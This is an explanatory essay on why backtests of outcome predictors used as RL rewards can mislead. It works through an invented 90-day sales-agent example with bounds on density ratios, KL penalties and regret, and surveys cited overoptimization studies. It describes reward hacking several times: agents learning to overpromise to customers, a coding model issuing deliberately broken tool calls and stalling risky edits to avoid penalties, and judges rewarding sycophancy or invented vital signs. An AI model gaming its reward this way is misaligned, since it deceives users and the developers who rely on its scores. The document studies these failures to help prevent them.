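# Testing outcome predictors on past episodes and on policies trained against them

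## The two tests and why their answers can differ

An outcome predictor is a model that takes a record of what an AI agent did, such as a sales conversation, and estimates a result that nobody has observed yet, such as whether the customer will still be paying in three months. Developers use such predictors in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many current agents. Training needs a score for every attempt within minutes or hours, but the results that matter to a business or a laboratory often take months. Before relying on a predictor, developers commonly run a backtest, in which they compare its forecasts for past cases with the known results. But training changes the agent, which may then produce cases unlike those in the backtest. A second test, on the trained agent's own cases, can therefore give a very different result.

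### A sales agent whose result takes 90 days

Suppose a company sells software subscriptions through a chat agent built on a language model. Its goal is for customers to renew after 90 days, because a sale is worth little if the customer leaves soon afterwards.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, given the conversation so far. In practice, it is the language model with its current weights. An *episode* is one complete conversation. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of episodes, each episode receives a numerical reward, and an update to the weights makes episodes with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

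Renewal is the natural reward, but the company will not know whether a customer renewed until 90 days after the conversation. So it fits an outcome predictor on its *logged episodes*, which here are last year's conversations between human sales staff and customers, each paired with a record of whether the customer renewed. The predictor takes a transcript and returns a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. The *ground truth* is whether the customer renewed, as the billing records eventually show.

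The company is invented, but similar agents are in use. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel service, that negotiates room prices with hotel managers. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a learned model of human preferences, supplemented by a second language model acting as judge and by fixed rules. In a live comparison on 9,653 conversations, it reached agreement in 25.26% of its negotiations, against 19.32% for the older system. Fliggy can count agreements quickly, so it does not face the full 90-day problem.

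*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) comes closer. It is a vendor's account of its own sales agent, which was fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations, only 17.4% of which had a known outcome. Training favored replies that came just before visible progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy. The field trial measured results over a longer period, subtracting refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended. Neither agent learned from a predicted renewal, but some recommendation software does learn from predictions of this kind. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an algorithm that optimizes a fitted function of short-term signals in place of customer retention.

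### What a backtest compares

The best test of a forecaster is to have it predict future events and wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that this can take months or years, so researchers use events that have already resolved instead. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, define backtesting as evaluation on historical events where the ground truth is known. The sales company can backtest its predictor on, say, 10,000 of last year's conversations that it didn't use to fit the predictor.

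Four averages are in play, and it helps to keep track of when the company can know each one.

- Predicted value on logged episodes: the predictor's average score on last year's conversations. The company can compute this at once.
- True value on logged episodes: the share of those customers who renewed. This is already in the billing records.
- Predicted value under the optimized policy: the predictor's average score on conversations that the agent produces after training. The company sees this figure throughout training, since it is the thing that training pushes up.
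- True value under the optimized policy: the share of the trained agent's customers who renew. Nobody can know this until the trained agent has talked to real customers and 90 days have passed.

A backtest compares predicted value with true value on logged episodes. The company's income, however, depends on true value under the optimized policy. To check the predictor there, the company needs *on-policy episodes*, which are episodes produced by the policy being tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between a predictor's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy under the optimized policy.

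Most real backtests go beyond averages by scoring each forecast separately or checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. These methods all still use logged episodes, and most weight each kind of episode by how common it was in the logs.

### A pitch that overpromises

Suppose that 99% of the logged conversations are ordinary. The predictor gives each a 0.5 probability of renewal, and half of those customers renew. In the other 1%, the salesperson promised features that the product lacks. The predictor gives these conversations 0.9, but only 20% of the customers renew. This error could easily arise if the predictor puts weight on how enthusiastic a customer sounds at the end, because a false promise makes the customer enthusiastic and the customer discovers the missing feature later.

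On the logs, the predicted value is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the true value is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.497. The average gap is 0.007, which most companies would consider excellent.

The company then trains the agent, starting from a policy that behaves like last year's staff. In a typical batch, almost every conversation gets a reward of 0.5, and the occasional overpromising one gets 0.9. Because 0.9 is well above average, the update makes overpromising more likely. The next batch contains a few more overpromising conversations, and the update reinforces them again. Suppose training stops when they make up 80% of episodes.

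| | Logged episodes | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of overpromising episodes | 1% | 80% |
| Predicted value | 0.504 | 0.82 |
| True value | 0.497 | 0.26 |
| Gap | 0.007 | 0.56 |

Predicted value has risen to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, while true value has fallen to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. Out of 1,000 customers, the company used to keep 497 and now keeps 260, while its training curve shows an improvement of more than 60%. The predictor has not changed. It was always wrong by 0.7 on the overpromising pitch and right on everything else, so the average gap between predicted and true value is 0.7 times the pitch's share of episodes. Both that share and the gap grew by a factor of 80, which is the density ratio for this kind of episode.

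Breaking the backtest down by type of pitch would have exposed the problem. About 100 of the 10,000 test conversations contain the pitch, and the predictor predicts 90 renewals from them, where the records show 20. But the tester would have to think of that breakdown before training had shown which kind of conversation matters. The overall average would not have helped much, because chance variation in renewals moves it by about 0.005, which makes a gap of 0.007 hard to tell from noise. Scoring each forecast separately does little better, since the predictor's mean squared error is 0.254, compared with 0.249 for a predictor that gives the true probabilities.

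The direction of the error also matters. If the rare 1% were instead a blunt, honest pitch that the predictor scores at 0.2 although 90% of its customers renew, the backtest would show a gap of the same size with the opposite sign. Training would then make the honest pitch rarer still, and the gap would shrink toward zero. The company would miss an opportunity, but its renewals would not collapse. The two errors have different effects because reinforcement learning multiplies the episodes that score high, including those that score high by mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue more generally that a reward model can be accurate on average over the data while optimization still concentrates the policy where the model's errors are large.

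The example is deliberately extreme. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and this would slow the rise of the pitch. They may also forbid the behavior. Zeng and colleagues' negotiating agent, for example, has "no over-promising" among its guardrails. When the team saw the agent exploiting the reward, they rewrote the judge's instructions or added a rule, which works only for faults that somebody has noticed.

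### Three reasons a good backtest can mislead

A backtest can mislead because its accuracy figure is wrong. Suppose the transcripts in the company's archive include a note that staff added after the customer cancelled. The predictor can use the note to identify the outcome, so its measured accuracy will not hold on new conversations, even those with the same sales staff. This is called leakage, and in principle the company can fix it using only the archive, by removing the note and running the test again.

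The figure may also be correct, but for episodes unlike those the trained policy produces. In the overpromising example, 0.007 correctly measures the predictor's average error on last year's mixture of conversations, but the trained agent produces a different mixture. Zhao describes the general pattern as covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here, a customer who hears the pitch has a 20% chance of renewing both before and after training. The logs lack coverage, meaning they contain too few episodes of the kind the optimized policy produces.

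More logged data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model too simple to match human judgment everywhere. With unlimited data from the starting policy, training finds the model's best overall fit to human judgment on that policy's outputs, but this is generally not the best fit once the policy changes.

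*R-Align* (2026) compares reward models' accuracy on fixed sets of labelled examples with the performance of policies trained against those models, and finds correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38. On one of those sets, however, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and so narrow a range makes a correlation hard to detect. A stricter score on that set, which also took account of the models' stated reasons, had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using plain accuracy to predict policy performance than against testing on stored data.

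*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a wholesale produce firm in which an agent buys stock every morning for 90 days, and customers who receive short deliveries reduce their orders weeks later. Optimizing daily scores for restocking single items raised the scores but lowered 90-day profit. A score for one item on one day leaves out how dispatch fees, aging stock and a shared pool of cash link the mornings. The daily score was a hand-made stand-in, not a predictor fitted to past outcomes, so the result shows the two values diverging but does not test a backtest.

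The remaining possibility is that the same behavior now leads to different outcomes. Suppose customers share their experiences online and come to distrust the company's chat agent. Honest, ordinary conversations, word for word the same as last year's, might now lead to renewal 40% of the time instead of 50%. Zhao calls this concept shift, a change in the rule that connects input to outcome. When using the predictor causes the change, researchers call it performative prediction. Testing on the archive cannot detect the change, however large the archive is or however well it covers the agent's behavior, because it records how customers responded before the change.

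The causes can occur together, and you can't distinguish them from a single disappointing renewal figure, but they need different remedies. A leak requires a cleaner archive. Missing coverage requires outcomes from the kinds of conversation the trained agent has, and old outcomes are sufficient if they are available. If customers have changed, only new outcomes will help.

### What the delay adds

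This would be a modest nuisance if the company could check quickly. It could let the trained agent talk to a few hundred customers, find that 26% renewed where the predictor had forecast 82%, and go back. The company can still run this check when the outcome takes 90 days, but a great deal of training can happen before the results arrive.

Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, argue that elapsed time matters less than the number of predictions a system makes without feedback. Their example is an online bookshop that adds new titles daily and recommends ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. They note that if results take a week to arrive, a popular service can make millions of predictions about a new item before receiving any. In reinforcement learning, the number of updates matters most, because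 each update can move the policy further from the behavior recorded in the logs.

That number can be large. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the coding model behind the Cursor editor on live users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, they would release 432 versions in 90 days.

Suppose the sales agent trains on live customers on the same schedule, and its use of the pitch rises from 1% to 80% over the first 100 updates, or about three weeks. The first renewal figures arrive on day 90. They cover customers from day 0, when the pitch was still rare, so the renewal rate is about 49.7% and appears to confirm the backtest. The rate then falls as later customers reach their own 90-day mark, and the company doesn't see the full drop to 26% until around day 111. By then the agent has gone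 through more than 500 updates. If the agent trains on simulated customers instead, the 90-day wait doesn't begin until somebody deploys it.

Cursor's team is in a much easier position because users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour. Their model still learned to game its reward. It issued deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. It also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The team caught the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

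The sales company could look for early signals, such as refund requests in the first week. Mann and colleagues propose a similar approach for ebooks, combining the furthest page a customer has reached after one day with a separate estimate of how that page relates to finishing the book. But the company would have to use past customers to estimate how early refund requests relate to later renewal, and that relationship may not hold under the new pitch. A customer who has heard that the missing feature arrives next month has no reason to ask for a refund in the first week.

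## What a small error on past episodes guarantees

In the sales example, training made the overpromising pitch 80 times more common, which increased the predictor's average error 80-fold. The same arithmetic works for any predictor and any policy. Applied to a backtest result, it gives a limit on how wrong the predictor can be after training, although the limit is often too loose to be useful.

### Reweighting the logged error

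Let p(y) be the probability that the logging policy, here last year's sales staff, produces episode y, and let q(y) be the probability that the optimized policy produces it. The *density ratio* is w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Let e(y) be the predictor's error on the episode, meaning its score minus the true chance of renewal. The optimized policy's average error is the sum of q(y) × e(y) over all episodes. Since q(y) equals p(y) × w(y), this gives

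average error under the optimized policy = sum of p(y) × w(y) × e(y).

This is the logged average again, except that each episode's error now counts w(y) times. No episode counts more than the largest ratio, so

size of that average error ≤ largest w × average size of the error on the logs.

For the sales company, the ratio is 80 for the overpromising pitch and about 0.2 for an ordinary conversation. The average size of the logged error is 0.007, so the limit is 80 × 0.007 = 0.56, which equals the observed gap. The gap is usually smaller than the limit, but they are equal here because all of the predictor's error is on the kind of episode whose frequency training increased by the largest factor.

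The formula uses the size of each error, ignoring its sign. Suppose another 1% of the logs consisted of the blunt, honest pitch that the predictor underrates by 0.7. The two errors would cancel, so a backtest that compares averages would show no gap, even though the average size of the error would be 0.014. The company can't calculate that figure directly from its records, because they show whether each customer renewed but not how likely the customer was to renew. It has to estimate renewal rates for groups of similar conversations, which misses errors that cancel within a group.

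The largest ratio is also a crude measure, because one unusual kind of episode can determine it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use averages instead. They multiply the predictor's root-mean-square error on its training data by the square root of the average squared ratio. In the sales example this is 0.07 × 8.0, which again gives 0.56. Adding a kind of conversation that rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000, a ratio of 100,000, raises the limit based on the largest ratio to 700, which is useless because the quantity it limits cannot exceed 1. The limit based on averages rises only to 0.60.

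Ratios can easily become large in long episodes, because the ratio for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios for the agent's replies. If the agent becomes 1.25 times as likely to give each of 20 replies, the ratio for the conversation is about 87. Tang and colleagues also treat the change in prompts separately. If the company doubles the share of small firms among its customers, every ratio for a conversation with a small firm doubles too.

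Both limits fail if the optimized policy does something that the logging policy never did. If all of last year's conversations were in English and the agent starts answering in Portuguese, the density ratio is infinite, and the backtest puts no limit on the error for the Portuguese answers. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the ratio is normally finite when the logs come from the model itself, but it can be extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings that a reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced it once in 100 attempts would have a density ratio of some 580 digits. Theoretical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model is fitted to people's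 judgments, often assumes that the ratios are bounded, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out.

A finite ratio may be no more helpful than an infinite one. With a logged error of 0.007, the simpler limit exceeds 1 once the largest ratio exceeds 143. A kind of conversation that makes up 0.03% of the logs also has a 5% chance of not appearing among 10,000 test conversations.

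Better methods cannot remove the dependence on coverage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how to choose among a language model's responses using an imperfect reward model. They prove that for any method, however much computing it uses, there are cases where it falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of √C times the reward model's root-mean-square error, where C is the better policy's average density ratio relative to the starting policy. If C is 64 and the error is 0.07, the shortfall in such cases is at least 0.14.

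### What a KL penalty changes

A penalty on the *KL divergence* holds the ratios down. The divergence is the average of ln w(y) over the optimized policy's episodes, and is zero if the two policies are identical. For the sales agent it is 0.8 × ln 80 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.99), or about 3.2 nats.

The standard RLHF objective, as Liu and colleagues set it out, is the average score minus a constant times this divergence. Call the constant β, the price of one nat. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one episode to another must bring no net gain. The move gains the difference in score and costs β times the difference in ln w, so the two must be equal. It follows that

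q(y) = p(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z,

where p is now the starting policy and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the sales example the starting policy behaves like last year's staff, so the same p serves for both.

The pitch scores 0.9 and an ordinary conversation 0.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the pitch by exp(0.4/β). Raising the pitch's share from 1% to 80% moves its odds from 1 to 99 up to 4 to 1, a factor of 396. Since ln 396 is 5.98, β must be 0.4/5.98, or about 0.067. With that β, the penalty for the 3.2 nats is 0.21, and the policy gains 0.32 in predicted value.

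| β | Share of overpromising episodes | KL divergence (nats) | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.528 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 0.99 | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| 0.067 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 96.8% | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.210 |

The values in the middle of the table change quickly with β because β is inside an exponential. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the pitch five times as common. A value of β that was safe with one predictor may be unsafe with another, since doubling the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving β.

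True value is below its starting level of 0.497 in every row. A stronger penalty reduces the loss, but the predictor still favors the wrong pitch. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point in general terms, calling the penalty a last-resort hedge that does not repair the reward. It also reports that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the penalty. One of its examples uses rule-based rewards, so success there is weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward is a fitted forecast.

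KL divergence is also a lenient penalty for the episodes that matter to the coverage bound. Making a one-in-100 behavior universal gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, and doing the same for a one-in-a-million behavior gives 13.8, so the penalty triples while the density ratio grows 10,000-fold. For this reason, both Huang and colleagues and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio instead of its logarithm. In Huang and colleagues' version, an episode's ratio rises linearly with its score. With β at 0.067, the pitch would reach about 7% instead of 80%, although the same β is not quite equally strict under the two penalties. The stricter penalty would hold back a rare pitch that really worked as much as one that didn't.

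### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a reward model's low error on the data can rule out a bad policy. They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how far its true value falls below the best achievable, divided by the difference between the best and worst achievable values. For the sales company, a policy that never overpromises has the best true value, 0.5, and one that always overpromises has the worst, 0.2. The trained agent's true value of 0.26 therefore gives it a regret of 0.8, while last year's staff had a regret of 0.01. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has a low average error on the data but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret.

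They also show that a low enough error rules this out, provided the data give some probability to every possible action in every situation. In the sales example, training without a penalty switches to the pitch only if the predictor scores it at least as high as an ordinary conversation. The true difference is 0.3, so the predictor's errors on the two must add up to at least 0.3. They raise the average error least if they all fall on the pitch, which makes up only 1% of the logs, and there they add 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Any predictor with an average error below 0.003 therefore ranks the two correctly, and training on it gives zero regret. The company's predictor has an average error of 0.007, which is too high for this guarantee to apply.

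In general, the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action in the data. Fluri and colleagues show that their threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If the pitch occurred in one conversation in a million, the error would have to be below 0.0000003. In a backtest on 10,000 conversations, chance variation in renewals would be much larger than that.

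The negative result identifies which data sets are unsafe for a given acceptable error. For any bad policy whose episodes are rare enough in the data, the proof constructs a reward model that gives those episodes the top score and matches the truth everywhere else. Its average error is tiny because the episodes are rare, but the bad policy is optimal for it. Suppose the company accepts any predictor with an average error below 0.001, and the pitch makes up 0.1% of its logs. A predictor that overrates the pitch by 0.7 and is otherwise perfect has an average error of 0.0007, so the company accepts it. Training against it without a penalty then produces an agent that always overpromises, with a regret of 1.

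Collecting a more varied archive doesn't always solve this. If there are more than 1,000 distinct ways to overpromise, each involving a different missing feature, at least one must make up less than 0.1% of any archive, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could comply in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and most of them will hardly appear in the training data.

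Adding a penalty solves part of the problem. With full coverage and a low enough error, Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalized policy has lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already optimal for the penalized objective, but they don't guarantee how much lower. For any fixed error and penalty strength, they again find unsafe data sets. They extend this result to RLHF with a KL penalty when, for every prompt, the starting policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

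These negative results allow a reward model to give arbitrarily high scores, which can outweigh any penalty. A renewal forecast cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the error can grow. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio at the KL-penalized optimum can exceed exp(1/β). With β at 1, the largest possible ratio is 2.7, so an error of 0.007 on the starting policy's episodes can grow to at most 0.019. But with a penalty that large the policy hardly changes, and the pitch goes from 1% to 1.5% of episodes. With β at 0.2, the ratio can reach 148, which puts the bound on the error above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

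Revenue forecasts have no such ceiling. Suppose a predictor overestimates revenue by $100,000 in one conversation in ten million, which adds one cent to its average error. A policy that produces such conversations once in 1,000 raises its predicted revenue by $100 per conversation, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can reach any predicted value with almost no KL divergence and no change in its true value. They also prove that a KL penalty is enough to prevent this when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. The two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

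### How much weight worst-case results can bear

Fluri and colleagues call a data set unsafe if even one bad reward model would pass the test. They don't ask how likely a learning algorithm is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri says in his summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is still unknown how many real failures arise this way. So the theorems show that training can go wrong despite a low backtest error, but they don't give the probability that it will.

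In the sales example, a predictor that overrates the pitch by 0.7 has an average error of 0.007. A predictor that overrates every conversation by 0.007 has the same average error but is harmless, because a constant added to every score cancels out in Z. Training proceeds as if the error were absent, and the gap stays at 0.007. Accordingly, the bound on regret in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) depends on how much the error varies between episodes and ignores any constant part.

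Dandapanthula and colleagues came close to the worst case in experiments with real language models. In one, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and a second model judged the answers and rewarded agreement with the user. The first model was wrong only 3.1% of the time, so the judge's fault rarely showed. The researchers restricted each question to two possible answers so they could calculate the KL-penalized optimum exactly. At that optimum, with the equivalent of β at 0.25, the error rate rose to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%. Drawing the 256 answers from a distribution designed to cover the policies that training might produce reduced it to 2.1%.

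The researchers built in that failure by telling the judge to favor agreement. In their other, more natural experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and a judge scored how complete they were. When the researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight of the original model's notes and then trained against the judge, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they used eight notes from the broader distribution instead, the share was 1.0%. A company whose outcome takes 90 days to observe cannot copy this remedy quickly.

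Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated settings, including traffic control. In the traffic simulation, average speed correlated with shorter journeys under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to increase average speed blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. In all five settings, training without a penalty left true reward below that of the starting policy. Most of the settings came from earlier research on reward hacking, so the results don't show how common such failures are. With the right penalty, training improved on the starting policy in every setting, but the reported results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a company still waiting for renewals can't identify.

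### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if a predictor's errors average zero, it can overestimate, on average, the option that scores highest. Suppose the company has two sales scripts that both lead to renewal half the time, and the predictor independently rates each one either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chance. The company picks the script with the higher score. Three times out of four, at least one script is overrated, so the company picks an overrated one. The chosen script's score therefore averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, although its true renewal rate is 0.5. With ten scripts, the average is just under 0.6.

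Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their figures, this overestimate falls to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The overestimate grows with more candidates. Huang and colleagues study the common practice of generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score, and prove that the loss from reward-model errors can grow with the square root of N.

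Selection of this kind makes forecasts too optimistic, but it doesn't by itself make the agent worse. If errors are unrelated to quality, high-scoring scripts are still better on average than low-scoring ones. When quality and error are both normally distributed with the same spread, half of a script's lead in score is real on average, so a predicted gain of ten percentage points yields about five. The overpromising pitch does harm because the predictor's error is largest where quality is poor. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull extreme estimates back toward the average. This corrects the forecast, but if it shrinks every score by the same proportion, it leaves the ranking of scripts unchanged. Halving all the differences between scores has the same effect as doubling β.

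A backtest can detect these overestimates if it groups conversations by score. In the sales company's test set, only the overpromising conversations score 0.9, so grouping by score would reveal their low renewal rate. Unlike a breakdown by type of pitch, this check doesn't require guessing which behavior training will favor. If the renewal rate matched the score in every group, and the logs came from the starting policy, the exact KL-penalized optimum for a single kind of customer would have no gap. That optimum multiplies the probability of all conversations with the same score by the same factor, so an average error of zero within each group stays zero.

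Real training doesn't favor all behaviors with the same score equally. Suppose 1% of archived conversations contain the false promise, after which 20% of customers renew, and another 9% contain excellent service, after which 97.8% renew. The predictor gives both 0.9, and 90% of the combined group renew, so the predictor passes the check. If the agent learns to make false promises more easily than it learns to give excellent service, the forecast for its conversations stays at 0.9 while their renewal rate falls toward 20%. Scores would also have to match renewal rates within each kind of customer, because the agent does not choose whom it talks to. And training may push scores to 0.97 or 0.98, where the archive has too few conversations to form a group.

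## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Theoretical results bound how far true value can fall when a policy trains against a flawed predictor, but measuring how far it actually falls requires the true value of the policy's episodes at many points in training. The sales company would have to wait 90 days for the outcomes at each point. In an experiment, researchers can replace the slow outcome with one they can compute immediately, such as the score of a trusted model or the final state of a simulator.

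### A trusted scorer in place of the outcome

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later work. They studied language models that follow written instructions, for which the true reward would be people's judgments of the responses. Collecting enough of these judgments was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. Researchers call such a model the *gold* reward model.

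1. The starting policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one.
2. They fitted a smaller reward model to these labels. It plays the part of the outcome predictor.
3. They optimized the policy against the predictor alone.
4. They scored the resulting responses with both models, at increasing amounts of optimization.

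The researchers made 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% to test the predictors, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Testing on the held-back comparisons is a backtest that uses gold scores instead of billing records. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

### How hard best-of-n selection pushes

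Gao and colleagues optimized the policy both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the distribution of kept responses moves further from the starting policy as n grows.

The size of the move depends only on n, as long as no two responses tie. Take a response that scores higher than a fraction u of the starting policy's responses. As one of the n candidates, it wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). It could appear in any of the n places, so selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this density ratio over the kept responses gives

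KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The ratio never exceeds n, so the sales predictor's error of 0.007 can grow to at most 0.07 under best-of-10 selection. The actual error after selection is 0.067, because 9.6% of batches of ten contain at least one overpromising conversation, and selection always picks one from those batches.

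When scores tie, the formula overstates the divergence, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound. Best-of-160 selection would raise the share of conversations containing the overpromising pitch from 1% to 80%, the same share as in the trained sales agent. The formula gives a divergence of 4.1 nats for this selection, but the true value is 3.2, because all ordinary conversations score 0.5 and the choice among them is random.

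### Where true value peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that it rose and then fell while the predicted score kept rising. They fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

In each formula, α describes the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. The researchers chose the formulas by trying several on the data rather than by deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using results up to n = 1,000, then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

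To illustrate the best-of-n curve, suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.15, and the predicted score rises by 0.7 for each unit of d. Gao and colleagues found that predicted scores rise roughly in a straight line.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 0.57 |
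| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.21 | 0.40 |

The slope of the true curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The peak is therefore at 4 nats, with a height of α²/(4β) = 0.6. The predicted column shows no sign of this peak, and the predicted gain there is already more than twice the true one. The true curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping early gives up little of the gain. Best-of-10 selection, for example, achieves five sixths of the maximum.

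For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 4.1, or 16 nats, and the gain there is 1.01. A developer who believed β was 0.20 would expect the peak at 55 nats, train that far, and end with a gain of 0.74. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

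Larger predictors had a smaller β, so true value peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although predictors fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that predictors with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. This supports backtesting, but their predictors all shared one architecture and one source of labels, so they probably also shared many of their mistakes.

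Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality only make the forecasts too optimistic, so they cannot explain why true value falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the predictor was fitted on, which is a failure of coverage. In their experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the curve without changing the curve itself, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

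Fitting a new predictor during training should help, because the new labels cover the policy's current behavior. If α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances sum to d, splitting the training into k equal rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.1 from 1.01 to 2.42. The sales company would need new renewal data before each of the last three rounds, so it would wait 270 days in total.

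### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can then gain at most σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves.

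The data set a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in the model they carry no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, the two ceilings together are

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share relevant to a given prompt. Smaller budgets waste data, and larger ones risk overoptimization. With 10,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 9.2 nats if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and 4.6 if one in 100 is. Developers can't easily measure p, which is an idealized quantity, so the formula is more useful for planning how a budget should grow than for choosing a stopping point.

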